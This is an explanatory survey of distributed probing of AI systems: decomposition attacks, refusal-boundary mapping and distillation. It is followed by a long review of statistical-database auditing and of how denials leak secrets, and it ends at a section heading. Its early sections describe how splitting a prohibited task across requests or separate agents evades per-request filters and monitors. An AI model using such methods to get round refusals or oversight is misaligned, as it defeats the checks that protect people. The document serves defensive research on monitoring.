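# Detecting adversarial probing of AI systems spread across individually benign queries

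## What distributed probing is and why single requests do not show it

In distributed probing, an attacker sends a computer system many requests, each acceptable alone, and combines the answers to learn something the system should withhold. Database researchers studied this problem long before AI companies encountered it, because hospitals and census agencies wanted to release totals and averages without exposing any one person's information. Operators of large language models now face a similar problem, since a model may refuse a request but answer a series of smaller questions that together provide the same information.

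The simplest case takes two questions. Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983) describes an electrical engineering department with only one female professor. Suppose that its five professors earn a total of $500,000 and the four men earn $410,000. Neither total reveals anyone's pay, but subtracting one from the other shows that the woman earns $90,000. A rule that every total must cover at least three people would allow both questions. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) gives a version with counts, in which someone asks how many people in a database have a certain disease, then how many people not named X have it. The difference shows whether X has the disease. This method is now called a differencing attack. *Differencing Attack*, a tutorial from the privacy software project OpenDP, uses the term for a similar exercise with incomes.

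### The basic terms

A query is a single question that a user sends to a database or an AI model. An auditor is a procedure that decides whether a database may answer a query, given the queries it has already answered. In Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, the auditor checks whether the new answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal something. Compromise occurs when the answers so far reveal something the system should protect. For Denning and Schlorer, that meant a sensitive fact about an identifiable person that the user did not already know. For an AI model, it may be a set of instructions or the model's own skill. An auditor prevents compromise by denial, which means not answering the query; an AI model's denials are refusals and blocks.

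A monitor is the AI service's counterpart of an auditor, a procedure that flags or blocks requests, accounts or groups of accounts. A stateless monitor judges each request alone, while a stateful monitor judges it together with earlier requests. Denning and Schlorer had already divided database controls similarly, into "memoryless" ones and ones that keep an audit trail. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most language model services still rely on stateless defences.

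To pick out the earlier requests that matter, a stateful monitor needs linkage, which is evidence that several requests or accounts belong to the same party. This evidence can come from payment details, network addresses, devices, or similarities between the requests themselves.

Every monitor flags some harmless activity. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests, accounts or periods that it flags, and the choice of unit matters a good deal. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) counts harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) counts weeks in which an alarm went off although no attack was under way. A rate of one per cent means about one false alarm every two years if the unit is weeks, but 10,000 wrongful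 refusals a day if the unit is conversations and the service handles a million of them daily.

### What attackers want

One aim is to get prohibited help through a decomposition attack, which splits a prohibited task into permissible requests and combines the answers elsewhere. Suppose an operator has told a tutoring model not to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks for the main causes of the French Revolution, then for a sensible order to cover them in, then for a sample paragraph on bread prices, and pastes the replies together at home. The pupil now has an essay that the model would have refused to write. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) automated the method in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* and called the pieces dual-intent questions, because honest people ask them too. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) retell a case from a threat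 report in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities had language models draft their cover letters and answer the interview questions. A provider would not want to refuse a request for a cover letter.

In boundary mapping, by contrast, someone sends requests to learn where a model or its filter starts to refuse. For example, a user might send forty versions of one ghost story to a storytelling model for small children that refuses frightening tales. Each version is slightly scarier than the last, and the user notes which ones the model will continue. The user has no interest in the stories, but can use the record of responses to write a later request that stays just within the limit. Refusals are as useful as answers for this purpose.

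In capability mapping, someone sends requests to learn what a model can do. For example, a user might give a model two hundred crossword clues of varying difficulty and score its answers to learn which puzzles are worth giving it. An attacker can use the same method to measure abilities that the provider would rather not disclose.

The remaining aim is to copy the model's abilities. In a distillation campaign, someone collects a model's answers in bulk, without permission, to train another model. The questions might be as harmless as school mathematics, but the second model still picks up some of the first one's skill. Khilar tested a small model that got 3.5% of a standard set of word problems right. Training it on 1,000 questions with answers added 7.5 percentage points, and training on 10,000 added 15.9, though these answers came from an existing collection and not from a live model. According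 to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), laboratories also routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones; the company's complaint was about outsiders who had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Copying a model and mapping a filter's boundaries can look alike. Jagielski and Papernot's 2020 paper *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* distinguishes copying from reconnaissance by motive. A thief wants a copy that gives correct answers, even where the original is wrong. Someone doing reconnaissance wants a copy that reproduces the original's mistakes, so they can use it to prepare a later attack. Boundary mapping is a form of reconnaissance because its value lies in showing where the filter errs.

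### Jailbreaks, escalation and heavy use

In a jailbreak, the attacker words one request so that the model gives a prohibited answer, and anyone who reads that answer can tell that the safeguard failed. Glukhov and colleagues base their theory on the contrast between this attacker, whom they call a security adversary, and an "inferential adversary". They score the security adversary one or zero, depending on whether the output falls within a set of impermissible outputs. They score the inferential adversary by how far the answers have moved it towards impermissible knowledge, however innocent each answer looks. A model could therefore resist every jailbreak and still leak that knowledge. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) similarly classifies harm as direct if any single message realises a harmful intent, and contextual if only a set of messages taken together does so.

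Gradual escalation inside one conversation is closer to distributed probing. Crescendo, a well-known attack of this type, starts with innocent remarks and leads the model turn by turn to the prohibited answer. But the final reply is as incriminating as a jailbreak's, and one transcript contains the whole history.

An attacker can also feed a decomposed task through a single conversation, but where the pieces go affects detection more than the splitting does. In the 2026 experiments, Brown and colleagues tested whether a standard monitor could tell cybersecurity exercises from ordinary software work. When all the pieces went through one conversation, the monitor caught nearly every attack at modest false-positive rates. When a coordinating program gave the pieces to separate agents, each with a fresh context and what looked like a routine engineering job, the same monitor caught 20% of attacks.

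Request volume is a poor indicator of probing. A translation agency may send thousands of requests a day that yield nothing harmful, even when combined. Khilar's simulated campaigns sent about 1,640 queries a week through 50 accounts, or roughly 33 per account, which matched the traffic of typical users. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught essentially none of these campaigns.

### Hard cases

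Based on these contrasts, distributed probing meets two conditions: no single answer reveals what the provider protects, and one party combines the answers, including denials, into something the provider means to withhold. Several kinds of honest user come uncomfortably close to meeting both.

A customer who compares models before buying is probably the hardest legitimate user to distinguish from a prober. The customer runs a standard test through the service, perhaps from ten staff accounts, and keeps the scores. This looks like capability mapping, and it can also look like distillation. When Khilar had harmless groups of three or ten accounts work through a set of mathematics problems, they set off the monitor in 79–80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. The customer falls outside the definition only because the provider does not want to withhold the scores from a buyer, and the requests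 do not show that permission.

Safety researchers map refusal boundaries as part of their work. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, graded from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and two paraphrases of each. Every model is tested on all 900 items, each in a fresh context, to see whether it refuses. Fifty of the 300 requests come from a public collection of harmful prompts and would probably stand out individually, but the hundred borderline ones are what someone mapping a boundary would send. A monitor also cannot count on researchers to identify themselves. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates harmless questions near the refusal line, using instructions that ask for short, casual wording that sounds like real users and discourage explanations such as "for my thesis".

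In theory, a class of students with the same homework is easy to distinguish from a probing campaign, because nobody collects the students' answers. But the service receives a burst of near-identical requests from many accounts. Khilar gives the homework deadline as an example of the harmless coordination that any campaign has to stand out from to be detected.

Sun and colleagues distinguish linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect with one another, and an access coalition is a party that can pool all the answers it receives. Whether probing has taken place depends on the coalitions, but the service can observe only the groups. Thirty students with an account each make thirty groups and thirty coalitions, while an attacker with thirty unconnected accounts makes thirty groups but only one coalition. An office that shares a login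 makes one group but contains many coalitions.

### Why better judgement of single requests cannot settle it

In January 2025 a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to press reports that Brown and colleagues cite in their 2025 paper, he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. People planning a party ask the same question in the same words, so even a filter that interpreted the question perfectly would have no grounds for treating him differently from them.

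Suppose an attacker and some harmless users all send the same request. They differ in what they do with the answer, which happens only after the monitor has decided whether to block the request. A stateless monitor sees only the request, so it blocks every sender with the same probability *b*. Raising *b* stops more attacks but raises the false-positive rate for that request by the same amount. If one sender in a thousand is an attacker, always blocking the request turns away 999 harmless users for each attacker it stops.

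Filters that judge single requests can still detect some attacks, because attackers' requests are not always identical to those of harmless users. In the 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available filter model, by measuring the probability that it ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. The filter scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces of decomposed tasks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. Even these scores may overstate the filter's ability, because the safe pieces in this test came from different questions than the unsafe ones and could differ in topic or difficulty. Sun and colleagues avoided this mismatch by collecting 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of software that their 91 attack tasks required.

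A model also judges each request separately when deciding whether to refuse, and this has the same weakness. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 answered about 1% of the harmful questions when the researchers asked them directly, but 48% of the pieces those questions were split into.

A defence therefore has to consider requests together, which raises three questions. The first is what the answers have revealed so far, which can be worked out by subtraction for two salary totals but not for answers in ordinary prose. The second is what a refusal reveals. *Formal approaches to information hiding* warns that a refusal can itself disclose information, and the user with the forty ghost stories relies on this. The third is who is asking. Sun and colleagues describe two worlds in which a service's records are identical, with the same requests from the same accounts in the same order. In one world three of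 the accounts belong to strangers, and in the other the people behind them pool their answers somewhere else.

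## How harmless totals reveal a secret, and how an auditor checks for it

When every answer is a total, simple algebra shows exactly what a series of answers has revealed. Suppose a payroll database covers three employees, A, B and C, with salaries in thousands of dollars. It returns totals of 90 for A and B, 110 for B and C, and 100 for A and C. The two totals that include A add up to 190, and subtracting the total for B and C leaves 80, which is twice A's salary. So A earns 40, B earns 50 and C earns 60. With only two of the three totals, none of the salaries could be worked out.

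Database designers first tried to prevent this with fixed rules about which questions to answer. The rules failed one after another, so researchers turned to auditors.

### A minimum group size and the tracker

The simplest rule refuses any total that covers fewer than *k* people. It doesn't protect A, B and C if *k* is 2, and it also needs an upper limit. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows why with an invented college of 12 employees, where Dodd is the only female computer science professor. Subtracting the total for everyone else from the whole payroll gives her salary, $15,000. The rule must therefore also refuse groups of more than *n* − *k* people, where *n* is the number of records. With *k* = 2, the college would answer questions about groups of two to ten.

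Differencing still works within those limits. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so the difference of $15,000 is again Dodd's salary. Jan Schlörer had already described this kind of attack, and Denning and colleagues call the group of four an "individual tracker". The attacker must know enough about Dodd to pick her out and must build a new tracker for each new target.

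The paper's main contribution is a general tracker, a single group *T* that works against everyone. Let *C* be a group too small to ask about, and write q(*C*) for its total. The attacker asks about two larger groups, "*C* or *T*" and "*C* or not *T*". Anyone outside *C* belongs to exactly one of them, while anyone in *C* belongs to both. Adding the two totals therefore counts everybody once and the members of *C* once more:

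q(*C* or *T*) + q(*C* or not *T*) = q(everyone) + q(*C*)

Since everyone is either in *T* or not, this rearranges to:

q(*C*) = q(*C* or *T*) + q(*C* or not *T*) − q(*T*) − q(not *T*)

All four totals on the right are answerable if *T* has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. Adding fewer than *k* people to such a group cannot push it over the upper limit of *n* − *k*, and the same is true for the group of people outside *T*. In the college, with *k* = 2, the seven men can serve as a tracker.

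| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men, plus female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |

The formula gives 119 + 90 − 104 − 90 = 15, or $15,000. Dodd is a woman, so adding her to the women leaves their total at 90, and the two 90s cancel. For a group with both men and women, the attacker would need all four totals. If a group is too large to ask about, the attacker finds the total for the people outside it and subtracts that from the total for everyone.

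Raising *k* gives only limited protection. No general tracker can exist once *k* exceeds a quarter of *n*, but Denning and colleagues found a "double tracker", built from two nested groups, that works for *k* up to a third of *n*. With *k* = 4, the college would answer questions only about groups of four to eight of its 12 employees, and a double tracker would still reveal Dodd's $50 political contribution. To rule out this method, a database of a million people would have to refuse every total covering fewer than about 333,000 of them. Even then, an individual tracker would usually exist.

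Trackers are also easy to find. The paper proves that a general tracker exists whenever *n* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. Real records usually vary far more than that, which is also what makes them worth studying. In one medical database, Schlörer found that ten characteristics were enough to tell 98% of the records apart. Schlörer also calculated that, if every value of a characteristic is equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so an attacker could find one by guessing. Nobody had tested this thoroughly on real databases.

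Denning and colleagues concluded that no database can keep individual records completely secret while giving exact statistics for any group a user chooses. An operator could add noise to the answers, which a later section covers, or restrict the groups. For example, it could divide people into fixed blocks of at least two and answer only for whole blocks. Moving money from one member of a block to another would then change none of the answers, so no series of questions could determine anyone's exact salary. However, users couldn't get statistics for a group that includes only part of a block.

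### Limiting the overlap between questions

Trackers rely on pairs of questions about nearly the same people, so another rule is to limit how many people two questions may share. In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton worked out how much protection this gives. In their model, each answer is the total of exactly *k* people's values, any two questions share at most *r* people, and the attacker already knows *l* of the values.

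Prior knowledge can replace a question. In one of the paper's examples, which has nine political donors, the three in the sugar industry gave a total of $120,000 and the three in the north-east gave $90,000. Two donors belong to both groups, so subtracting the totals shows that the remaining sugar donor gave $30,000 more than the remaining north-eastern donor. Anyone who knows that this north-eastern donor gave $60,000 can work out that the sugar donor gave $90,000.

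The paper proves that compromise takes at least 1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r* questions. To isolate one person's value, the attacker has to cancel out every other value they don't already know, so each person whose value must be cancelled has to appear in at least two questions. The first question contains at least *k* − (*l* + 1) such people, and each later question can repeat at most *r* of them.

For A, B and C, *k* is 2, *r* is 1 and *l* is 0, so the bound is two questions, but the true minimum is three. A closer count explains the difference for an attacker who starts with no knowledge. To isolate the target, the attacker must add some totals and subtract others. If an added total includes the target, its other *k* − 1 members must all cancel against subtracted totals, which takes at least (*k* − 1)/*r* subtracted totals. At least one subtracted total must leave the target out, since otherwise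 the target would cancel too. All *k* members of that total must cancel against added totals, which takes at least *k*/*r* added totals. The attacker therefore needs at least (2*k* − 1)/*r* questions, or three for A, B and C.

Dobkin and colleagues also give an attack that achieves this minimum when *r* is 1. The attacker arranges some people in a grid with *k* − 1 rows and *k* columns, leaving the target outside it, then asks for the total of each row and the total of each column together with the target. The sum of the second set of totals exceeds the sum of the first by *k* times the target's value. With *k* = 2, the grid is a single row containing B and C, and this is the attack that opened the section. With *k* = 100, it takes 199 questions and a database of at least 9,901 people. They also prove that a small enough database can't be compromised under these rules. For *k* = 100, *r*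 = 1 and an attacker with no prior knowledge, that means any database of fewer than 5,050 people.

With looser limits, a user can learn a secret with far fewer questions. Suppose a hospital answers only totals over exactly 100 patients and lets no two questions share more than ten patients. By the paper's results, someone who already knows nine suitable patients' values needs at least ten questions to learn another patient's value, and 19 are enough. The hospital would be safe if it stopped each user after nine questions, but few researchers could do their work within that limit.

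Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, judged that the number of questions required was no practical hindrance in typical settings. They also noted that the rule prevents a hospital from publishing figures both for all its patients and for those who had a particular treatment, because the smaller group lies inside the larger one. Another drawback they listed is that the rule does nothing about users who cooperate. If one person asks about A and B, a second about B and C, and a third about A and C, no single user has asked two overlapping questions.

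### An auditor for sums

Both rules are based on the shape of the questions rather than on what the answers reveal together, so they permit some dangerous combinations and forbid many harmless ones. An auditor checks directly whether the answers together reveal a secret. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982) designed Audit Expert, the standard auditor for sums, in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*.

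The auditor writes each question as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each person the total includes. In the order A, B, C, the question about A and B is (1, 1, 0). A user can add and subtract answers and multiply them by any number, and the rows combine in the same way. So the answers reveal A's salary exactly when some combination of the rows for the answered questions equals (1, 0, 0), the row for A alone.

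There are too many combinations to try them all, so the auditor uses row reduction, the school method for solving simultaneous equations. The auditor subtracts rows from one another until each begins with a one in a column where all the other rows have zeros. If the answers reveal anybody's value, one of the resulting rows will have a single nonzero entry. The table works through the example.

| Stage | A | B | C | Total |
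|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Second answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 110 |
| First row after reduction | 1 | 0 | −1 | −20 |
| Second row after reduction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 110 |
| Third question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Third question minus the reduced first row | 0 | 0 | 2 | 120 |

After two answers, every reduced row still contains two people, so all three salaries are safe. The third question leaves a row that contains only C, and halving that row gives C's salary of 60. A's and B's salaries then follow from the other rows, so the auditor must deny the third question. The last column is only for the reader. The auditor decides from the ones and zeros, without looking at any salary.

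According to Adam and Wortmann, checking a question takes at most about *n*² steps for a database of *n* people. The auditor stores fewer than *n* reduced rows of *n* entries each and may have to subtract every one from the new row. They considered the method suitable for small databases. For 10,000 employees, *n*² is 100 million steps, which a present-day computer completes in well under a second. For a census of 300 million people, it is 90 quadrillion.

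Auditing takes less computation when the questions have a regular form. Suppose the database lists people by age and gives totals only for unbroken ranges, such as everyone from 30 to 45. The total for a range is the difference between two running totals, one up to the end of the range and one up to just before its start. Each running total can be drawn as a point, and each answered question as a line joining two points. The answers reveal a person's value exactly when a path of lines connects the running total just before that person to the one just after, so the auditor only has to track which points are connected. According to Adam and Wortmann, later work by Chin and colleagues reduced the work to about *n* steps per question in this case, as long as there are fewer than *n* questions.

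Audit Expert's guarantee is exact but narrow, because it checks only whether a user can work out an individual's exact value. After the first two answers in the example, a user knows that C earns exactly 20 more than A, and the auditor allows this. Adam and Wortmann note that Audit Expert offers no protection against partial disclosure.

The guarantee also depends on what the auditor knows about its users. B knows B's own salary, so a single total for A and B tells B what A earns. An operator can handle this by entering the row (0, 1, 0) in B's log at the start, but only if it knows which account is B's. Cooperating users can still get around the check, because each user's log can be safe while the logs together are not. A shared log for all users would solve that problem, but it would limit what the auditor can answer. Once the auditor has answered *n* − 1 questions that do not follow from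 one another, any further independent answer would reveal every value. From then on, it can answer only questions whose answers follow from those it has already given, and one busy user could bring everyone to that limit.

### Where exact auditing becomes intractable

Row reduction treats each value as if it could be any number. But many sensitive facts are a plain yes or no, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, and an attacker who knows this can deduce more. Suppose a hospital reports that exactly one patient in each of these groups has the disease: V, A and B; V, B and C; and V, A and C. If V were healthy, exactly one of A and B would have it, exactly one of B and C, and exactly one of A and C. Those three counts add up to three, but they include each of A, B and C twice, so their sum would have to be even. So V has the disease and the other three are healthy. Audit Expert would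 have allowed all three answers, because row reduction also accepts solutions in which V is 0 and the others are a half each.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan showed in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000) that checking for such inferences in general is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. Two sets of patient records are enough to prove that V is safe if both fit all the answers and V is ill in one and healthy in the other. But no one knows whether a similarly short proof exists in every case where V is exposed. If an auditor could always decide correctly and quickly, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists do not expect.

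*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) proves the hardness by turning a known hard puzzle into an auditing problem. Given a list of trios of people, the puzzle is to decide whether some of the people can be chosen so that every trio contains exactly one of them. The paper's proof allows answers that contradict one another, which a truthful database would never give, but adding V to every trio removes this problem. The hospital then reports one case in each group of four. These answers are consistent, because V could be ill and everyone else in the groups healthy. If V is healthy, each trio contains exactly one case, so the patients who are ill form a solution to the puzzle. The answers therefore reveal that V is ill exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and an auditor that could always tell whether they do could also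 solve the puzzle.

This result is about the worst case. Modern solvers solve many large puzzles of this sort quickly, and ordinary researchers' questions may well be easy to audit, but an auditor cannot count on that when an attacker chooses the questions.

Some special cases remain easy. Kleinberg and colleagues give an efficient method for yes-or-no data when all the questions concern ranges along one dimension, such as age. This case is manageable because each answer fixes the difference between two running totals, and each person adds 0 or 1 to the total. Systems of limits on such differences can be solved quickly, and if the limits are whole numbers, so are the solutions. To check on one person, the auditor reverses that person's value and sees whether any solution remains. With ranges in two dimensions, such as age and income, the problem is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as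 the puzzle with the trios.

Jonsson and Krokhin sorted all types of question about attributes with a limited number of values into those that are easy to audit and those that are hard. For yes-or-no attributes, the easy types include asking whether the number of cases in a group is odd and whether a group contains any case at all. They showed that all types outside their easy class are hard if a conjecture about constraint problems holds, and that conjecture was proved in 2017. They also considered partial disclosure, where the answers narrow a value down to a few possibilities. This can be harder to detect than exact disclosure. For some types of question about an attribute with four possible values, such as a pay band, an auditor can easily tell whether the answers reveal someone's band, but not whether they narrow it to two.

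Another option is an auditor that is safe but overcautious. Shmatikov describes one that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed for yes-or-no data. It looks for pairs of people who have opposite values and appear in exactly the same questions. Swapping the two values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers cannot reveal either one. If everybody has such a partner, nobody's value is exposed. The check is quick, but it denies some harmless questions.

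Maxima need a different test. The highest salary in a group is somebody's exact salary, and only the owner's identity is hidden. Suppose the higher earner of D and E makes 9 and the higher earner of D and F makes 4. D makes at most 4, so E must make 9, while the 4 could belong to D or F. In general, the auditor finds the lowest maximum among the groups that include each person, which is the most that person can earn. If only one member of a group could reach the group's maximum, the answers reveal that member's value. Medians hide identities no better. Dobkin and colleagues proved that, in a database of distinct values, 17 questions about the medians of groups of nine are enough to establish one person's exact value.

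An auditor can handle sums alone or maxima alone, but it faces the hard problem again when a database answers both. Suppose A and B together earn 90 and the higher salary is 50. One of them must earn 50 and the other 40, so A's salary has only two possible values. Similarly, if a pair's total and maximum are both 1, one member has the value 1 and the other 0. An attacker can use such pairs to turn ordinary numbers into yes-or-no values and then ask for sums over the trios in the puzzle. An exact auditor for mixed questions would therefore have to solve the puzzle too, even though the database contains no yes-or-no facts.

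### Checking a finished log or each question in turn

An offline auditor examines a finished log of questions and answers to find out whether they revealed anything secret, while an online auditor decides whether to allow each question before the database answers it. For A, B and C, an offline auditor would report that all three salaries had been revealed, which might help an investigation but would come too late to protect the employees. An online auditor would allow the first two questions and deny the third.

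Online auditing is usually the more demanding of the two, because the auditor has to check each new question against everything it has already answered. Lu, Li and colleagues try to reduce this work in *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* reports that running Audit Expert statically, instead of question by question, saves enough time and storage to make it usable on large databases.

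An online auditor's decisions also depend on the order of the questions. If users ask about A and C first and then about A and B, the auditor answers both and denies the question about B and C. None of the three is dangerous on its own, and the auditor denies whichever comes last. An offline auditor that receives a batch of proposed questions before answering any could instead choose which one to drop, such as the one that matters least to the researchers.

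An online auditor can apply an offline test to the log with the new question and its true answer added, and deny the question if the test fails. This works for sums of ordinary numbers, where the test never uses the answers. With maxima or yes-or-no data, however, the same question can be harmless for some answers and revealing for others. For example, a count of one case of a disease in two patients' records does not show which patient is ill, but a count of two shows that both are. The auditor must therefore use the true answer to decide, so the user learns something about that answer from a denial.

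## When a denial gives the secret away

Suppose a database holds one private number for each of three people. A user asks for the total, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the highest number, and the auditor denies the question. Its rule is to add the true answer to the log, run the offline test, and deny the question only if the log would then reveal somebody's exact number.

The user can work backwards from the denial. The highest number can't be below 5, because then the three numbers could not add up to 15. If it were above 5, the auditor would have given the answer, because it would not reveal whose number it was. The highest number must therefore be exactly 5, which means all three must be 5 to add up to 15. Shmatikov credits this example to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues use it in their survey of auditing, a chapter of Aggarwal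 and Yu's *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (2008).

The same thing can happen with only one kind of question. In *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (2010), Deng describes a user who learns that the highest of four values is 10 and then asks for the highest of the first three. If that is also 10, the auditor can safely answer. If it is lower, the fourth person must have the 10, so the auditor denies the question to hide this, and the user learns it from the denial. After an answer, the user can leave out another person and try again. Suppose all the values differ and the user works through a large database in blocks of four. On average, the first attempt identifies the person with the highest value in a quarter of the blocks, and the second does so in a third of the rest. Together, they identify one person in half the blocks, or an eighth of everyone in the database. In *Models and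 Algorithms for Data Privacy* (2006), Kenthapadi reports that attackers could use some of the auditors published earlier to expose a large fraction of the people in a database.

### Why a correct offline test fails online

The offline test was correct in these examples, because it checks only whether the answers determine anyone's value, and they did not. But the user also saw the auditor's decision, which depended on a number the user had not seen. The denial ruled out every database in which the auditor would have answered, and the offline test does not account for that. An AI model's refusals can reveal information in a similar way, as a later section explains.

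In another of Shmatikov's examples, an auditor leaks private values because it doesn't account for its own earlier denials. Three values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from narrowing any of them to a range one unit wide. A user asks for the total of the first two, and the auditor denies the question. The denial reveals that the total is at most 1 or at least 199, so both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the total of the second and third values, and the auditor answers 50, which looks harmless on its own. But a total of 50 rules out a second value of 99 or more, so the first two values must be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

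If the auditor also denies some harmless questions at random, a denial no longer proves anything, but it is still evidence. Suppose the three values that total 15 are whole numbers of zero or more. There are 136 possible combinations, and a user who considers them equally likely starts with a 0.7% probability that all three are 5. If the auditor always denies the dangerous question and denies harmless ones a tenth of the time, one denial raises that probability to 6.9%. If it makes a new random choice each time the question is asked, three denials in a row raise the probability to 88%.

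The auditor could remember its random denials and repeat them, but it would then have to recognise the same question in different words. "Everyone in sales over 40" and "everyone hired before 2005 with a company car" may be the same three people. Aggarwal and Yu's survey chapter notes that deciding whether two questions are equivalent can be intractable or even impossible in general, depending on the query language.

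### Auditors whose denials reveal nothing

In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a more thorough repair called simulatable auditing. They published the journal version, *Denials leak information*, in 2013. When the auditor decides whether to answer a question, it may use only that question, the earlier questions and the responses to them. It may not use the answer to the new question or anything else in the database. Formally, an auditor is simulatable if a second procedure, given only those questions and earlier responses, would always make the same decision, so a user could run that procedure to predict every denial.

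Such a denial reveals nothing because the auditor bases its decision only on the questions and past answers. These are the same for every database that fits the answers so far, so the auditor would deny the new question for all of those databases or for none. A denial therefore rules out none of them. It also doesn't change how likely the user should consider each one, because the denial is equally likely under all of them. The same argument applies to the next question, so a long run of denials also reveals nothing, and the auditor doesn't need to keep denied questions in its log.

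Some older methods already met this condition because they depend only on the questions. These include limits on group size and overlap, and the row reduction that Chin and Ozsoyoglu used for sums.

For other questions, simulatability makes the auditor withhold some harmless answers. An auditor that promises never to reveal an exact value has to treat every database on the list alike, so it must deny a question if the answer would reveal a value in any of them. In the first example, it must refuse to give the highest value whatever the three numbers are, even if they are 2, 4 and 9 and the answer would be harmless. With whole numbers, it refuses in 135 harmless cases to protect one dangerous case.

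### An auditor for maxima

Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that an auditor can handle questions about maxima in this way. It has to consider every possible answer to the new question. There are infinitely many, but only their rank relative to the earlier answers matters. After *t* answers there are at most 2*t* + 1 cases to check, since the new maximum can equal an earlier one, fall between two of them, or lie above or below them all. For each case that fits the log, the auditor runs the test for maxima from the previous section, which takes roughly one pass through the logged groups. With 1,000 past questions about groups of 100 people, this takes about 200 million steps, which an ordinary computer can handle.

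When the log contains one maximum, the auditor denies a question about a second group if either group has exactly one member that the other lacks. In Deng's example, the second question leaves out only the fourth person, so the auditor denies it every time, and the user can no longer tell whether that person has the 10. A question about just the first two people would be safe, because it leaves out two people and either could have the highest value. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) extended auditing to mixtures of maxima and minima.

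Deng applied the idea to tables of individual records, with names removed and details such as age made coarser. Users may ask for several versions of the same table, coarsened in different ways. A denial can leak information here too, so Deng's auditor also bases its decisions only on what the user has already seen.

### Keeping account of what denials reveal

Another approach is to let denials reveal information and keep track of it. In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014) describe an auditor that works out everything a user could infer from each denial and adds it to what the answers have revealed. The auditor then checks each new question against the whole record. In Shmatikov's example with ranges, the record would show after the first denial that the first two values were both very low or both very high. The auditor could then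 detect that an answer of 50 to the next question would expose all three values.

Unlike a simulatable auditor, which does not need to record its denials, the auditor Lu and colleagues propose must take earlier denials into account when it judges later questions. In return, it covers mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and deviations, which they treat as a series of convex optimisation problems, a type that computers usually solve efficiently. Keeping a record of denials would not be enough in the first example, though, because the denial itself exposes the three 5s. To be safe there, an auditor must also deny the question in some cases where the true answer would be harmless, so that a denial has more than one possible explanation.

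### Compromise as a change in belief

Simulatable auditors that protect only exact values have a problem when the values have known limits. Suppose a hospital publishes counts of patients with a disease. As Shmatikov points out, any count could equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it is ill. A simulatable auditor that must never reveal a value would therefore have to deny every count. Shmatikov takes this problem as a reason for auditors to look at the actual values, but their denials leak information because they look at those values.

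Sums of salaries have the opposite problem, because an auditor that treats each salary as if it could be any number allows answers that reveal far too much. Suppose two salaries lie between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. If their total is 190, both must be at least 90. Before seeing the total, a user would have put the chance of a salary that high at 10% for either person. Audit Expert would still give the answer, because row reduction finds no exact salary.

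Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also defined compromise as a large change in what a user believes. They assume that the user and the auditor start from the same probability distribution for the data. For each person and each range of values, the auditor compares the probability that the person's value lies in the range before and after the answers. With a tolerance λ, the answers are safe if:

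1/(1 + λ) ≤ (probability after) / (probability before) ≤ 1 + λ

If λ is 0.5, a probability of 10% may fall as low as about 6.7% or rise as high as 15%. The chance that these limits are ever broken must be at most δ over *T* questions, which an attacker may choose based on earlier answers.

The allowance δ lets the hospital answer some questions again. Suppose each patient independently has a 10% chance of having the disease. In a group of 1,000, a count from 67 to 150 keeps every patient's probability within the limits for λ = 0.5. The count falls outside that range about once in 10,000 times, so the auditor can allow the question. In a group of ten, only a count of one stays within the limits. Other counts occur 61% of the time, so the auditor should deny the question. It can make both decisions without looking at the true count.

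The definition has to ignore very small ranges. Aggarwal and Yu's survey chapter notes that if the limits applied to arbitrarily narrow ranges, the auditor could answer nothing, so the published methods protect only ranges that had a reasonable probability to begin with. The method also needs a shared starting distribution based on common knowledge, such as published salary distributions. The chapter gives the example of an attacker who believes that all men are less than a foot tall. Any truthful statistic about height would change that attacker's beliefs enormously, so the auditor would have to deny it.

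### Auditing sums by sampling

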